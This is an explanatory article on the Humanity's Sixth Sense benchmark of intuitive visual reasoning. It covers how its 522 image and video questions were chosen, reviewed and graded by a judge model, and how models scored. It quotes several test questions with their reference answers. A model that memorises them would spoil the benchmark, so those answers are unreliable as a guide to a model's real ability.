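# Humanity's Sixth Sense: a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning in AI models

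## The benchmark, its makers and the basic terms

Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS) is a set of 522 questions, 288 about still images and 234 about video clips. It tests whether an AI model can work out what a scene implies but does not show. In one question, the model must judge from a photograph of a long run of library shelves full of bound law journals whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps. The video clips total 17.6 hours and have no sound, because the makers removed the audio so that the questions would test only vision. Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation to AI developers, and Elorian, a startup that builds models for visual reasoning, released HSS together on 7 and 8 October 2026.

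The paper *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's questions and how people and models did on them. In the paper, 20 people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, and the best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%. The questions are public on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. Scale also keeps a Scale Labs leaderboard, to which it adds new models as they appear. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place there, with 55.4%.

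The bookshelf question is one of six in Elorian's announcement, *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each tried it three times and wrongly answered every time that the shelf had too little space. They also missed the other five questions on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra gets more than half of HSS right, so the six questions are not representative of the whole set, but they show what kind of mistake the makers have in mind.

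### Benchmarks

A benchmark, in AI research, is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Every model gets the same tasks and is marked the same way, so its percentage score can be compared with another model's or a person's. Once most models answer nearly everything correctly, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain that they wrote a harder benchmark because language models had passed 90% on popular tests such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The new benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, has questions at the limit of what human experts know.

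Scale had already helped make a test of rare expertise before it turned to HSS. For HSS, Guo and colleagues wanted questions that any attentive adult could answer but that today's models would still fail. They rejected any question that called for professional training or symbolic calculation. A percentage score on HSS directly measures performance on 522 particular questions. How well it reflects "intuition" in general depends on how the makers chose and checked those questions.

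### How a model takes in a picture or a video

The models in HSS are multimodal, meaning they accept images or video as well as text, and they answer in text. *jina-vlm*, an introduction to one such system from the software company Elastic, describes the type as a generative language model with images added to its input. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. To bring in a picture, developers usually attach a second network, called a vision encoder, which divides the picture into small square patches and converts them into lists of numbers of the kind the language model already handles. The language model receives these visual tokens in the same sequence as the words of the question.

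The number of visual tokens per image is limited. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026), the specification sheet for a model of that name, gives a maximum of 4,096. That is ample for a photograph of a dog but may be barely enough for a library wall where the answer depends on a few narrow gaps. If the encoder loses a detail, the rest of the model cannot recover it through further reasoning. The model can only guess, unless its software lets it crop and zoom to look again.

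Video adds another loss, this time of moments. Most of the models in HSS did not receive the clips as video at all. Google's Gemini models accept a video file directly, but the GPT and Claude models do not, and for them Guo and colleagues turned each clip into a series of still frames. The standard rate was two frames a second, up to a maximum of 500 frames. For a long clip the researchers lowered the rate and kept the whole duration, so that the end of the clip was never missing. With a clip of *T* seconds, the rate in frames per second was

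min(2, 500/*T*).

The limit of 500 frames affects clips longer than 250 seconds, which make up at least a quarter of the total. For the longest clip, which lasts 28 minutes, the formula gives one frame about every 3.4 seconds. Some providers accept fewer images in one request. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, could take only 60, or one frame every 28 seconds of the same clip, so a whole event could happen between two frames. A model's frame budget is the largest number of frames it is given.

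Each frame carried a timestamp, and the prompt stated the clip's length and the sampling rate, so a model could work out elapsed time as well as order. Guo and colleagues shrank the frames to 768 pixels on the longer side, while still images could be as large as 4,096. A model's score on the video questions therefore depends on the frame sampling and the lower resolution as well as on its ability to interpret what happened.

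### Reasoning tokens and reasoning effort

Before replying to the user, current models usually write preliminary text in which they set out intermediate steps, try an answer, check it and sometimes change it. The pieces of this text are called reasoning tokens ("thinking tokens" in the paper). The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this text a model produces. Its levels vary by company and have names such as "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max".

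On HSS, the models' reasoning is much longer than their answers. GPT-6 Astra, at its "max" setting, averaged 2,896 reasoning tokens per question and about 40 tokens per answer. The average across all 25 models was around 4,000 reasoning tokens, or several pages of text, for questions such as whether a car fits between two other cars.

Where possible, Guo and colleagues ran each model at the highest effort setting that its provider's service actually applied. This is a fair way to let every model perform at its best, but the named levels aren't comparable across models. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 10,407 reasoning tokens per question at "high", while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 1,496 at "xhigh", nominally a higher setting, and scored slightly better.

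### Scale AI and Elorian

The paper lists 29 authors, 13 employed by Scale and 16 by Elorian. One of the Scale authors also has a post at the University of California, Santa Cruz. No outside group helped design the benchmark.

Scale's research site, Scale Labs, lists more than 20 benchmarks and over 100 models that it has evaluated, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Scale therefore evaluates models from companies in the market it sells to. It also has a less obvious stake in the result, because human-made data is part of its business. People wrote and reviewed every HSS question by hand, and a large gap between people and models on such questions suggests that developers may need more of that data. Nothing in the paper indicates that this stake affected the figures, but it is a reason to look closely at how the questions were chosen.

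Elorian has a more direct stake. Its founders are Andrew Dai and Yinfei Yang, who is one of the paper's authors. Chowdhry's *Elorian AI* (2026) says that Dai, the chief executive, spent nearly 14 years in Google's Brain and DeepMind divisions. Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026) reported that the company came out of secrecy on 9 April 2026 with $55 million in funding and a valuation of $300 million. Chowdhry lists its backers as Striker Venture Partners, Menlo Ventures, Altimeter and Jeff Dean, a prominent figure in Google's AI research. Dai told Bloomberg that the big laboratories' models have the intelligence of a three-year-old with pictures, and that better models could speed the use of AI in architecture, the car industry and robotics.

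Elorian did not start by training a large model from scratch. *Reasoning Doesn't Start With Language*, an August podcast interview with Dai (Lorica, 2026), outlines a plan to work on data, changes to the architecture and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and eventually on pre-training, the long and expensive first phase of building a model. The company released its first model, Glimpse, about a week after HSS. The 25 models in the paper all come from eight other companies, so the published table has no Elorian score.

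Elorian's approach rests on a claim about why today's models fail. According to Fast Company Middle East, a model such as Gemini turns an image into a detailed description in words and then reasons about the words, whereas Elorian's models will form a three-dimensional internal map of the scene and reason about that. Taken literally, the first half of this claim is wrong, or at least too simple, because the image enters the model as visual tokens, which are lists of numbers, and the model never has to write a description. The claim is more plausible for the reasoning tokens that come next, which are words. Some of what matters in a scene is hard to put into words, such as the width of a gap on a shelf or the slight sag in a chain, and a model that reasons in words may lose such details before it answers. In *What If AI Could Actually See?*, an interview in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk,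 the proposed remedy is to let models think in images instead of translating them into words.

HSS scores cannot show whether this is right. One would expect low scores if verbal reasoning loses visual detail, but also if the vision encoder loses the detail first, or if models have seen too few examples of everyday physical and social situations in training. The benchmark records whether an answer is correct, and all three faults can produce the same wrong answer.

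Dai's favourite examples would not qualify for HSS, the test that his company helped to build. He told Lorica that models cannot reliably count 13 people in a crowded room, and gave counting the 12 buttons on a coat as the sort of complex visual task that adults manage. The rules of HSS exclude any question that a careful enough look at the picture would answer, because its makers wanted to test inference and leave eyesight to other benchmarks. A model could therefore get much better at counting buttons and gain little on HSS.

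None of this makes the scores wrong, and the makers have reduced the grounds for suspicion by publishing the questions, which lets other researchers rerun the models. But Elorian helped define the shortfall that it hopes to sell a remedy for. The claim that the scores reveal a distinct faculty that current methods of building AI leave undeveloped is an interpretation of the measurements, and it is also Elorian's business case.

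### Why the makers think it matters

Guo and colleagues give a practical reason for the benchmark. Companies want to put AI agents, systems that act as well as answer, into homes, vehicles and workplaces. People in those places constantly rely on unstated inferences. They notice a toddler edging toward the stairs, or sense who is in charge in a room they have just entered. An agent that misses these inferences will misjudge what the people around it are about to do and what they expect of it, so Guo and colleagues call the ability to make them a core necessity for such agents.

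The argument is plausible, and for a household robot it is hard to dispute, but Guo and colleagues do not test it. The models in HSS do not act on anything. Each one receives a finished picture or clip and writes a reply, with up to 1,200 seconds before the request times out. A robot helping someone on a staircase would have to respond much faster, though its task would be easier in some ways, since it could hear and could move to get a better view. To show that a higher HSS score makes for a safer or more useful agent, someone would have to compare the scores with how agents behave among people.

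## What intuitive visual reasoning means, and the eleven kinds of question

Guo and colleagues say that HSS tests intuitive visual reasoning. They define an inference as intuitive if it is fast and automatic, relies on everyday experience rather than step-by-step derivation, and is one people can make even when they would struggle to explain how. They place this ability between perception, which registers what a picture contains, and deliberate logic. In one HSS clip, for example, a person runs after a bus and then stops, and the model must infer why. Many viewers would probably have an answer before they could name the detail that suggested it.

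The definition draws on research on people, some of it decades old. To turn it into a benchmark, Guo and colleagues set three rules for including a question and sorted the questions into eleven kinds. Some questions do not fit the definition, which limits how well an HSS score measures intuition.

### The research behind the definition

Guo and colleagues take their general idea of intuition from *Pathfinding* (Kotler, Mannino and colleagues, 2025), a review of what neuroscientists know about it. According to the review, researchers roughly agree that intuition is "an experience-based process resulting in a spontaneous tendency toward a hunch or hypothesis", though an earlier count found at least twenty definitions. Kotler and colleagues distinguish intuition from insight and analysis by how much a person knows about the way to the answer. Intuition gives only a direction, such as yes or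 no, approach or avoid. Insight gives a clearer view of the way but leaves the details uncertain. In analysis, the person understands every step.

Guo and colleagues paraphrase the hunch as a judgment. This small change in wording matters because a benchmark needs answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, and a hunch can be wrong and still be an intuition.

Guo and colleagues follow a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein in treating intuition as skilled pattern recognition in environments with regularities that a person can learn. Drivers judging a parking space meet that condition because they have had plenty of chances to learn how large a gap a car needs. Few adults have had similar practice with horse-drawn ploughs or 1920s aircraft engines, and HSS includes questions about both.

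The word "fast" in the definition rests mainly on one experiment. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds. The participants had to respond only if a picture contained an animal. Reaction times include the time it takes to move, so the researchers also recorded the brain's electrical activity to estimate how long the seeing took. About 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a signal specific to pictures without an animal developed at the front of the head. The researchers concluded that the visual part of the task takes less than 150 milliseconds. In experiments of this kind, the earliest hand movements come later but before 300 milliseconds, and people are right about 94% of the time.

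That is quick, but the participants were recognising something visible. They knew in advance to look for an animal and only had to decide whether the picture contained one. Under the rules of HSS, reviewers would reject such a question as pure perception. The experiment therefore does not measure how quickly people infer what a scene only implies, and Guo and colleagues give no comparable figure.

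*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013), the cited study closest to an HSS question, is about toppling blocks. It proposed that people judge physical scenes with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games. In this account, a person forms a rough three-dimensional model of the scene, runs it forward from slightly different starting conditions, and bases the judgment on the overall result.

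In the first of their five experiments, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks each and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each tower would fall. They rated every tower six times. The researchers' computer model produced its own rating, *J*, from *K* simulated runs:

*J* = (1/*K*) × [*F*(*x*₁, *p*₁) + … + *F*(*x*ₖ, *p*ₖ)]

Here *x* is the arrangement of the blocks with a random error in each block's position, *p* is a small random push, and *F* is the fraction of the blocks that fall in that run. The model matched people's ratings best when the position errors were about a fifth of a block's shorter side and the pushes were about as strong as a light tap. Its ratings then correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers removed the errors and the pushes, so that the model computed what the towers would really do, the correlation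 fell to 0.64.

So people's ratings were predictable but not especially accurate. Reduced to yes or no, they matched the true outcome 66% of the time. People rated one delicately balanced tower among the most likely to fall when it would have stood, so a panel of reviewers could have agreed unanimously on the wrong answer.

This matters because HSS treats the answer people agree on as correct, and a photograph from the web usually has no simulation to check that answer against. The danger is probably modest. Battaglia and colleagues note that such misleading arrangements may be rare in natural scenes, where most things are clearly stable or clearly unstable.

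Some researchers doubt that people run simulations in their heads. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a study of monkeys' brains, treats the question as unsettled and cites experiments in which people instead used a learned shortcut that was good enough for the task but rather inflexible. If people often use such shortcuts, a model might be able to match them without the internal three-dimensional map that Elorian wants to build.

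Guo and colleagues also cite a 2007 article by Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler on people's core knowledge of objects and space, and a 2017 article by Chris Baker and colleagues on mentalizing, which means working out what other people believe, want and perceive. *Mind Games*, a related 2017 paper by Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, summarises more than twenty years of studies of infants. Young infants have general expectations about how objects and substances behave, but their knowledge is incomplete and partly wrong, and it develops a good deal over the first years of life.

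These findings support the idea that people acquire this ability without being taught, though more strongly for falling objects than for office politics. Elorian says the ability develops from infancy to the early teens, by which time most people can guess what will happen next in a scene. People learn who belongs in a place, or who is in charge there, over years in a particular society, and adults from different societies may learn different answers.

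### The three rules for admitting a question

The rule against pure perception requires that the answer go beyond what the picture shows. Guo and colleagues discard a question if a sharp close-up of the relevant part of the picture would make the answer immediately obvious, because such a question measures eyesight. A question about the time on a distant clock would fail this test, because a close-up would show the time. The HSS question that asks which way the wind is blowing a striped flag passes, because even with a close-up, the viewer has to work out from the cloth's shape that it is streaming toward the camera.

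The stronger version of the rule, which excludes whatever a careful enough look would settle, differs from the close-up test because a careful look can take in the surroundings that a close-up cuts out. In one question, everyone in a photograph is looking in the same direction except one person, and the model must find the exception, a man in a black beanie who is looking to the right. A close-up of him shows only a man looking to the right, so the question passes the close-up test. But anyone who looks carefully at all the faces will find him and have little left to infer, so the question arguably fails the stronger version of the rule.

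Another rule bans specialist expertise and symbolic calculation. Two of Guo and colleagues' examples come close to breaking it. One shows a row of laboratory beakers in which one label is hidden, and the model must deduce it from the legible labels beside it, which form an arithmetic progression. This requires arithmetic, though it is easy. Someone who heard the visible labels read aloud in order could also solve it without seeing the picture, so this question is an exception to Guo and colleagues' claim that answers in HSS cannot be transcribed in this way.

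The other example is about a 1920s aircraft engine on a museum stand. The model must say whether the cage around a shaft would spin if the shaft did. The cage would not, because it is bolted to the engine casing. Everyone may be able to see the bolts, but a mechanic would know much better than most people which parts of such an engine turn.

The last rule is that a question must have only one sensible reading, and independent reviewers must agree unanimously on the reference answer, the human-written answer counted as correct in grading. Three rounds of review enforce this rule, and they eliminated most of the questions people wrote for HSS. Guo and colleagues say they admit a question only if reviewers agree that its answer is forced, not merely plausible.

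That is a high standard, and the wording of some questions does not match it. One begins by asking which team "likely" won a rugby match, and another is about the process that "most likely" created a muddy channel. In the question about people around a parked aircraft, the model must decide whether they are visitors or crew preparing it. The reference answer is crew, because the access panels are open. Open panels make crew more likely, but people also visit hangars while mechanics are at work, so the panels alone don't seem to rule out visitors.

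For questions about what people think and feel, Guo and colleagues make only the weaker claim that the results measure agreement with the annotators, not the truth about the people in the pictures. They point out that agreement within a demographically narrow group of annotators does not make an inference universal. The balanced tower in Battaglia and colleagues' experiment is a reason for some of the same caution about physical questions.

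None of the three rules requires an inference to be fast, automatic or hard for people to explain. The ban on expertise matches the part of the definition about everyday experience, but the rules would still allow a question that people answer slowly, by reasoning in several steps, as long as it needs no special training and everyone reaches the same answer.

The written format even works against inferences that are hard to explain. Reference answers average 67.5 words, and they tend to contain reasons. In one question, a light bulb hangs above a bald man with red glasses, and the model must say where it would land, relative to his body, if it fell. It would land behind him, and the reference answer supports this with an argument from the lighting: the bulb does not light his face, there is no shadow under his chin, and only the top of his head has a sheen. Some questions explicitly require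 an argument, such as the one about the muddy channel, where the model must give the visible evidence as well as the cause.

The person who wrote the light bulb question may have seen the answer instantly and found the reasons afterwards. But reviewers would have had trouble checking a question if nobody could explain why its answer was right, so HSS probably contains few such questions.

### The four domains and eleven subdomains

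Guo and colleagues sort the questions by what is missing from the picture. In *temporal and causal dynamics*, the missing part is another moment in time or the process that connects two moments. In *physical and spatial logic*, it is part of the physical scene, such as an object out of view, how heavy something is, or the view from a different position. *Social understanding* covers what people in the scene think and feel and the unwritten rules they follow. *Abstract and contextual inference* covers patterns, conventions and the results of changes not shown in the scene. Each question's writer assigned it to one of the eleven subdomains. The examples below are shortened from the paper.

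| Domain (questions) | Subdomain | Questions (images + videos) | What the viewer must work out | Example and reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal and causal dynamics (134) | Retrodiction | 50 (40 + 10) | What has already happened, from the traces it left | From which side did the traveller with two dogs enter the picture? From the bottom edge. |
| | Mechanistic causality | 33 (10 + 23) | What is physically driving a motion or change | Are the chains carrying the drag of the plough? Yes, they are taut. |
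| | Extrapolation | 51 (31 + 20) | What will happen next, or in the long run | A green truck reverses straight back. Who is in most danger? The man in green directly behind it. |
| Physical and spatial logic (176) | Hidden and invisible | 58 (28 + 30) | Objects out of sight, and invisible properties or forces | Which way is the wind blowing, from the striped flag? Toward the camera. |
| | Affordance and feasibility | 41 (34 + 7) | Whether things fit or work together | Would two more white books fit on the law-library shelf? Yes, in the gaps. |
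| | Spatial "alien viewpoint" | 50 (40 + 10) | What someone could see or reach from another position | If the child in the gold jacket made a quarter turn to the right, would they face the woman? No, they would have to turn around. |
| | Spatial reachability | 27 (12 + 15) | How far a person or object can extend or move | Could the blonde woman on stage touch the dark-haired woman by stretching out her arm? No, there is a clear gap. |
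| Social understanding (110) | Theory of mind | 51 (5 + 46) | What someone believes, knows, feels or intends | Who seems to be paying the least attention to the meeting? The blonde woman who is looking down. |
| | Social role, norm and power dynamics | 59 (23 + 36) | Roles, etiquette and unwritten rules | Are the people around the aircraft visitors or crew? Crew, because the access panels are open. |
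| Abstract and contextual inference (102) | Change and consequence | 70 (47 + 23) | What a change would lead to, or what change a result would require | If the engine's shaft spins, does the cage around it spin too? No, it is bolted to the casing. |
| | Patterns and pareidolia | 32 (18 + 14) | A regularity, or a familiar shape in random material | What is on the hidden beaker label? The value that fits the progression of the labels beside it. |

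Guo and colleagues deliberately varied the mix of images and videos widely between subdomains. Nearly all the theory-of-mind questions use video, because people reveal their intentions over time. The viewpoint questions mostly use photographs, because seeing only one angle makes the inference hard. Score differences between subdomains can therefore come partly from the difference between photographs and video.

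Guo and colleagues say their domains follow the way cognitive scientists divide the study of these abilities. They connect the division to core knowledge of objects and space, intuitive physics and mentalizing, and they added the abstract domain themselves. The domains match the cognitive science well for social understanding and more loosely for the rest. For example, *When it all falls down*, a paper on intuitive physics and spatial cognition, describes a single "mental physics engine" that represents what supports what, along with hidden properties such as mass and friction, predicts what will happen, and infers past causes. HSS places the hidden properties in its physical domain and the predictions and past causes in its temporal one.

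The same paper's experiments indicate that intuitive physics is more than a use of spatial cognition or working memory. This also fits the HSS domains poorly, because one domain covers both physical and spatial questions. A question about the wind in a flag counts toward the same score as one about the direction a child would face after turning. The domains are a sensible way to keep the questions varied, but they are weaker evidence of separate faculties that a model could have or lack.

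Some questions also fit more than one subdomain. The question about the reversing truck is in extrapolation, but its wording describes a change and the model must infer the consequence, which is how Guo and colleagues define change and consequence. The question about the falling light bulb is in change and consequence, but it is difficult because the model must judge how far the bulb is from the camera, which is a spatial matter. This overlap matters when comparing subdomains, and so does their size. Spatial reachability has only 27 questions, so each is worth 3.7 percentage points of the score.

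Pareidolia fits least well in a test of correct inference. It means seeing familiar things, especially faces, in clouds, stains or other random shapes, and Guo and colleagues themselves describe it as a hardwired bias. A model that detected no face in a cloud would be correct but would differ from people, so a question about pareidolia can only measure how closely a model matches human habits of seeing. The two pattern questions described here, about the beakers and the directions of gaze, have answers that do not depend on any bias.

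### Hard cases

"Are the actors in white touching anyone?" arguably requires inference, although people can normally see contact directly. In a flat photograph, two people can overlap while standing a metre apart, and a viewer has to use their relative size, the shadows and the position of their feet to tell overlap from contact. A close-up of the overlap may remove these clues, so the question could pass the close-up test.

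But people do the same thing whenever they see depth in a photograph, and most of them would call it seeing. Similarly, in the question about the plough, the viewer sees that the chains are straight and concludes that they are under load. This inference is very short, and a model that mistakenly sees the chains as slack will fail before reaching it. The close-up test gives reviewers a practical way to separate perception from inference, but it cannot make the boundary sharp, and many HSS questions require a model to get both right.

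The question about the traveller raises a different difficulty. It uses a mountain landscape by Paul Bril, who died in 1626, that shows a figure walking along a track with two dogs. The viewer finds the answer by following the track back to the edge of the picture. There was no real traveller or journey, so the answer is a fact about the composition. Tracing a painted line by eye is also close to the careful look that is supposed to disqualify a question. The distinction between right and wrong is fine too, since the reference answer is the bottom edge and the models that Elorian shows getting it wrong answered "the lower-left side".

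The reference answer to a question about a pile of debris is "cannot be determined". This can satisfy the rule about agreement, since several people can agree that a picture does not contain enough information. But it is a weaker example of intuition. Kotler and colleagues describe intuition as a pull toward some hypothesis, often with a strong feeling that it is true. Here the correct response is to resist any such pull and check what the picture can support. That ability is useful, and arguably more important for a household robot than guessing well, but it belongs to the deliberate thinking that the definition separates from intuition.

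The law-library shelf question shows how much can depend on wording. Elorian's announcement gives a nine-word version, which leaves out that the full question involves moving the books already on the shelf. If the books stay where they are, a single gap has to be wide enough, but if they can move, the viewer has to imagine closing up several small gaps and judge the total space. Answering no may therefore be more reasonable for the short version than for the full question the models were given.

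The other questions in the announcement seem to have been shortened too. The six questions there have 8 to 14 words each, while the questions in HSS average about 35. Those on affordance and feasibility, the subdomain that includes the bookshelf question, average 45. The short versions make HSS look more like a test of what people grasp at a glance than the full questions do.

### Long questions and long clips

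The questions about viewpoint are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that intuitive reasoning is fast. Guo and colleagues describe them as mentally re-projecting the scene to "calculate" what someone could see or reach from another position. These questions average 42 words, which take about ten seconds to read. To answer the one about the child in the gold jacket, a viewer has to find the child and the woman, see which way the child is facing, tell the child's right from the viewer's own, imagine a quarter turn and compare the result with where the woman stands. Some people may see the answer at once, but others will take the steps one at a time and perhaps turn their own body to check, which looks very much like step-by-step derivation.

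A long question can still call for a quick inference, because much of the text may only identify the right person or object. In a crowded photograph, a writer needs a phrase like "the musician closest to the left of the director" to avoid ambiguity. The rule about unanimous agreement probably makes questions longer for this reason. Once a reader has found the musician, it may be obvious whether he could reach the director without standing up.

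HSS fits the requirement that reasoning be "automatic" less well than the requirement that it be "fast". Guo and colleagues introduce the ability with examples of things people notice unprompted, such as tension behind a polite smile, but HSS always prompts the model with a question. A visitor to an aviation museum does not automatically wonder whether the cage around a shaft would spin, and many other HSS questions also begin with an imagined change that nobody would consider without being told to. The question directs attention to the relevant part of the scene, and often to the relevant possibility. A model could do well with this help and still fail to notice a danger that no one had mentioned, but if it fails even when prompted, it is unlikely to notice the same thing alone.

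Video adds the problem of length. Half of the clips are longer than 76 seconds, and some are much longer. In one 20-minute, low-resolution film, a man approaches a couple, and the model must say what he has noticed. He has seen the woman drop her handkerchief and goes over to return it. A person who sees the drop, around four minutes into the film, will understand the man's behaviour at once, so that part is intuitive. But the viewer must first notice the small object falling, and then remember it or know where to look for it again. An enlarged still from the right moment would show much of the answer, so the clip may also break the rule against pure perception.

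Researchers could adapt Thorpe and colleagues' method to find out which questions people answer by fast intuition. They could let people read a question, show them the photograph for a second or two, and see whether they still answer correctly. Questions that people can answer only after a long look would form a separate group, and comparing models on the two groups would show whether models have particular trouble with the intuitive ones. Guo and colleagues report no response times for their 20 participants, so nobody can yet divide the 522 questions this way.

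## How the tasks were written, checked and graded

The photograph of a law-library shelf in Elorian's announcement came from Flickr, where Janet Lindenmuth had posted it under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. An HSS annotator chose it and wrote a question about it, along with the answer that would count as correct. Three reviewers in turn then approved the task. Another language model grades each model's reply by comparing it with the written answer, without being given the photograph. This makes grading cheap and consistent, but a mistake in the written answer directly affects the scores.

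### Choosing the media and writing the question

Guo and colleagues took their images and clips from Wikimedia Commons, Openverse and the Internet Archive, which attach machine-readable licence information to each file. They accepted only public domain works and works under the Creative Commons licences CC0, CC BY and CC BY-SA, all of which permit redistribution. They rejected files whose licences ban commercial use or altered versions, and files whose rights they could not confirm. They also filtered candidate videos by keyword, which helped them avoid clips mainly about minors. The release credits each creator and includes copies of the files, so the tasks remain usable if links break.

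The licensing rules also affect what the pictures show. Old films, paintings, museum exhibits and public events are easy to find under such licences, while recent footage of private homes and offices is scarcer. This is probably one reason HSS contains horse-drawn ploughs and a 1920s aircraft engine, although the practical argument for the benchmark concerns AI agents in today's homes and workplaces.

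A data-annotation company recruited the annotators and paid them its standard rates. For each task, an annotator chose an image or clip from the pool, assigned it to a subdomain, and wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric listing what a correct reply must contain. No two tasks share an image or clip.

For the shelf, the annotator asked whether two more white books, similar in size to the *Brooklyn Law Review* volumes already there, would fit in front of the light blue book and before the separator. The reference answer is yes, with the explanation that there is free space in two places, and plenty of room if the books to the left of the separator shift left and stand more upright.

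### Three rounds of review

A finished task went through three independent rounds of review, and in each round a reviewer could pass it, send it back for editing or drop it. Reviewers dropped a task if the question was ambiguous, if the picture contained too little information, or if people did not all agree on the inference. An edited task started again from the first round. At least three people besides the author therefore approved each released task.

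| Stage | Tasks remaining | Removed in this round | Share of tasks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 3,466 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 1,164 | 2,302 | 33.6% |
| After round 2 | 559 | 605 | 48.0% |
| After round 3 | 522 | 37 | 93.4% |

Only 15.1% of the tasks passed review. Most of those rejected in the first round failed because the picture already showed the answer or because reviewers could not agree on a single answer. If a task was sent back for editing and later passed, Guo and colleagues count it only once, in the round where it finally passed.

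A high rejection rate shows that the reviewers were strict, but not necessarily that the surviving answers are right. One reviewer's approval was evidently weak evidence that a task was sound, since more than half of the tasks that passed the first round failed the second. The third round is more reassuring because reviewers found little left to object to.

Guo and colleagues do not say whether reviewers answered each question before reading the reference answer. If they did, three people reached the same conclusion independently, which is strong evidence that the answer is right. Reviewers who read the answer first only had to find it convincing, and a confident 67-word explanation of why a light bulb must be behind someone's head can convince a reader who would have guessed otherwise.

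### Whether model failures decided which tasks survived

Makers of difficult benchmarks often select questions that current models get wrong. Scale Labs says the image questions in VISTA, one of Scale's earlier visual benchmarks, were designed to challenge at least one prominent model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of simple tasks, favoured questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

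Guo and colleagues do not describe filtering the HSS tasks to keep only those that some model failed. They state that people wrote and reviewed all the tasks, and that language models were used only as the systems being tested and as graders. Such a filter would have partly accounted for the low scores. Wrong reference answers would also have been more likely to survive it, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong.

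The results slightly support the paper's account. Guo and colleagues analysed the errors of 24 models, and on 19 of the 522 tasks, fewer than five of the models failed. A strict filter would probably have removed most such tasks. An annotator could still have tried a draft question on a chatbot before submitting it, and the published procedure has no rule against that.

### Rubrics and the judge

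Each HSS rubric lists only the statements from the reference answer that a correct reply must include. A grader can check these criteria one at a time, and a reply has to meet all of them. The 522 tasks have 723 criteria in total. Exactly one criterion applies to 71.5% of tasks, and the rest average between two and three. Rubrics average 25 words and reference answers 67.5, so a model can usually pass without reproducing the argument in the reference answer.

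Claude Opus 5 judges the replies, marking each rubric criterion as met or unmet. It is also one of the 25 models under test, and Guo and colleagues later used it to label the causes of errors. For each reply, they give it the question, the reference answer, the rubric and the reply, but not the image or video. Claude Opus 5 gets only 30.5% of HSS right, so its own visual mistakes might affect the marking if it could see the image or video.

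The judge must treat the reference answer as correct whenever a reply disagrees with it. Different wording is fine, so "leftward" counts the same as "right to left". Hedges and near misses get no credit, and a reply that gives both the right answer and a contradictory one fails. Extra detail does not affect the grade unless it contradicts a criterion, so a model can reach the right conclusion for an invented reason and still pass.

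For each criterion, the judge returns a verdict and a one-sentence justification. If software cannot read the judge's output, Guo and colleagues request it again a limited number of times. If the output is still unreadable, they record a grading failure, which does not count as a wrong answer.

The grading can be strict. In one 148-second clip, a woman with dark sleeves and a dark apron takes objects from other workers, and the model must say why. The reference answer says she is inspecting quality by taking each piece, examining it and giving it back. In an experiment with tools, GPT-6 Astra correctly called her an inspector or supervisor who was checking the pieces, but it left out that she returned them. The reply met half the rubric, so it was marked wrong. Many readers would have accepted it, since the question asks only for her reason.

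### Pass@1 and the rubric score

The main measure in the paper is pass@1, the average share of single attempts that are fully correct. Let *n* be the number of tasks and *Aᵢ* the number of attempts at task *i*, normally three. If *c*ᵢₐ is 1 when attempt *a* meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, then

pass@1 = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*Aᵢ*) Σₐ *c*ᵢₐ

Guo and colleagues also define a more lenient rubric score, which gives partial credit. If task *i* has *kᵢ* criteria, and *v*ᵢⱼₐ is 1 when attempt *a* meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, then

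rubric score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*Aᵢ*) Σₐ (1/*kᵢ*) Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼₐ

Suppose the inspector question has two criteria, one for the inspection and one for the return of the pieces. In three attempts, a model meets both criteria twice and only the inspection criterion once. Its pass@1 on the task is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and its rubric score is (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3 = 5/6.

The two measures are identical on tasks with a single criterion, so partial credit could change the results only on the 28.5% of HSS tasks that have more than one. Every task has the same weight in the average, regardless of how many criteria it has or whether a provider's errors left fewer than three usable attempts.

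### How well three judges agree

To check whether the results depend on the judge, Guo and colleagues had judges from three companies grade the same replies from five models. They used one attempt per task. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model under test | Judge: Claude Opus 5 | Judge: GPT-5.6 Terra | Judge: Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.7 | 40.8 | 43.5 |
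| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.5 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9 | 25.2 | 27.1 |

All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. GPT-5.6 Terra was the strictest judge, with scores 2.4 points below the average of the other two. Agreement on the ranking was fairly easy to get because most of the models have very different scores. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were close, with only 0.2 points between them under GPT-5.6 Terra's grading. Many neighbours on the full leaderboard are less than a point apart, so using another judge could easily swap some of them.

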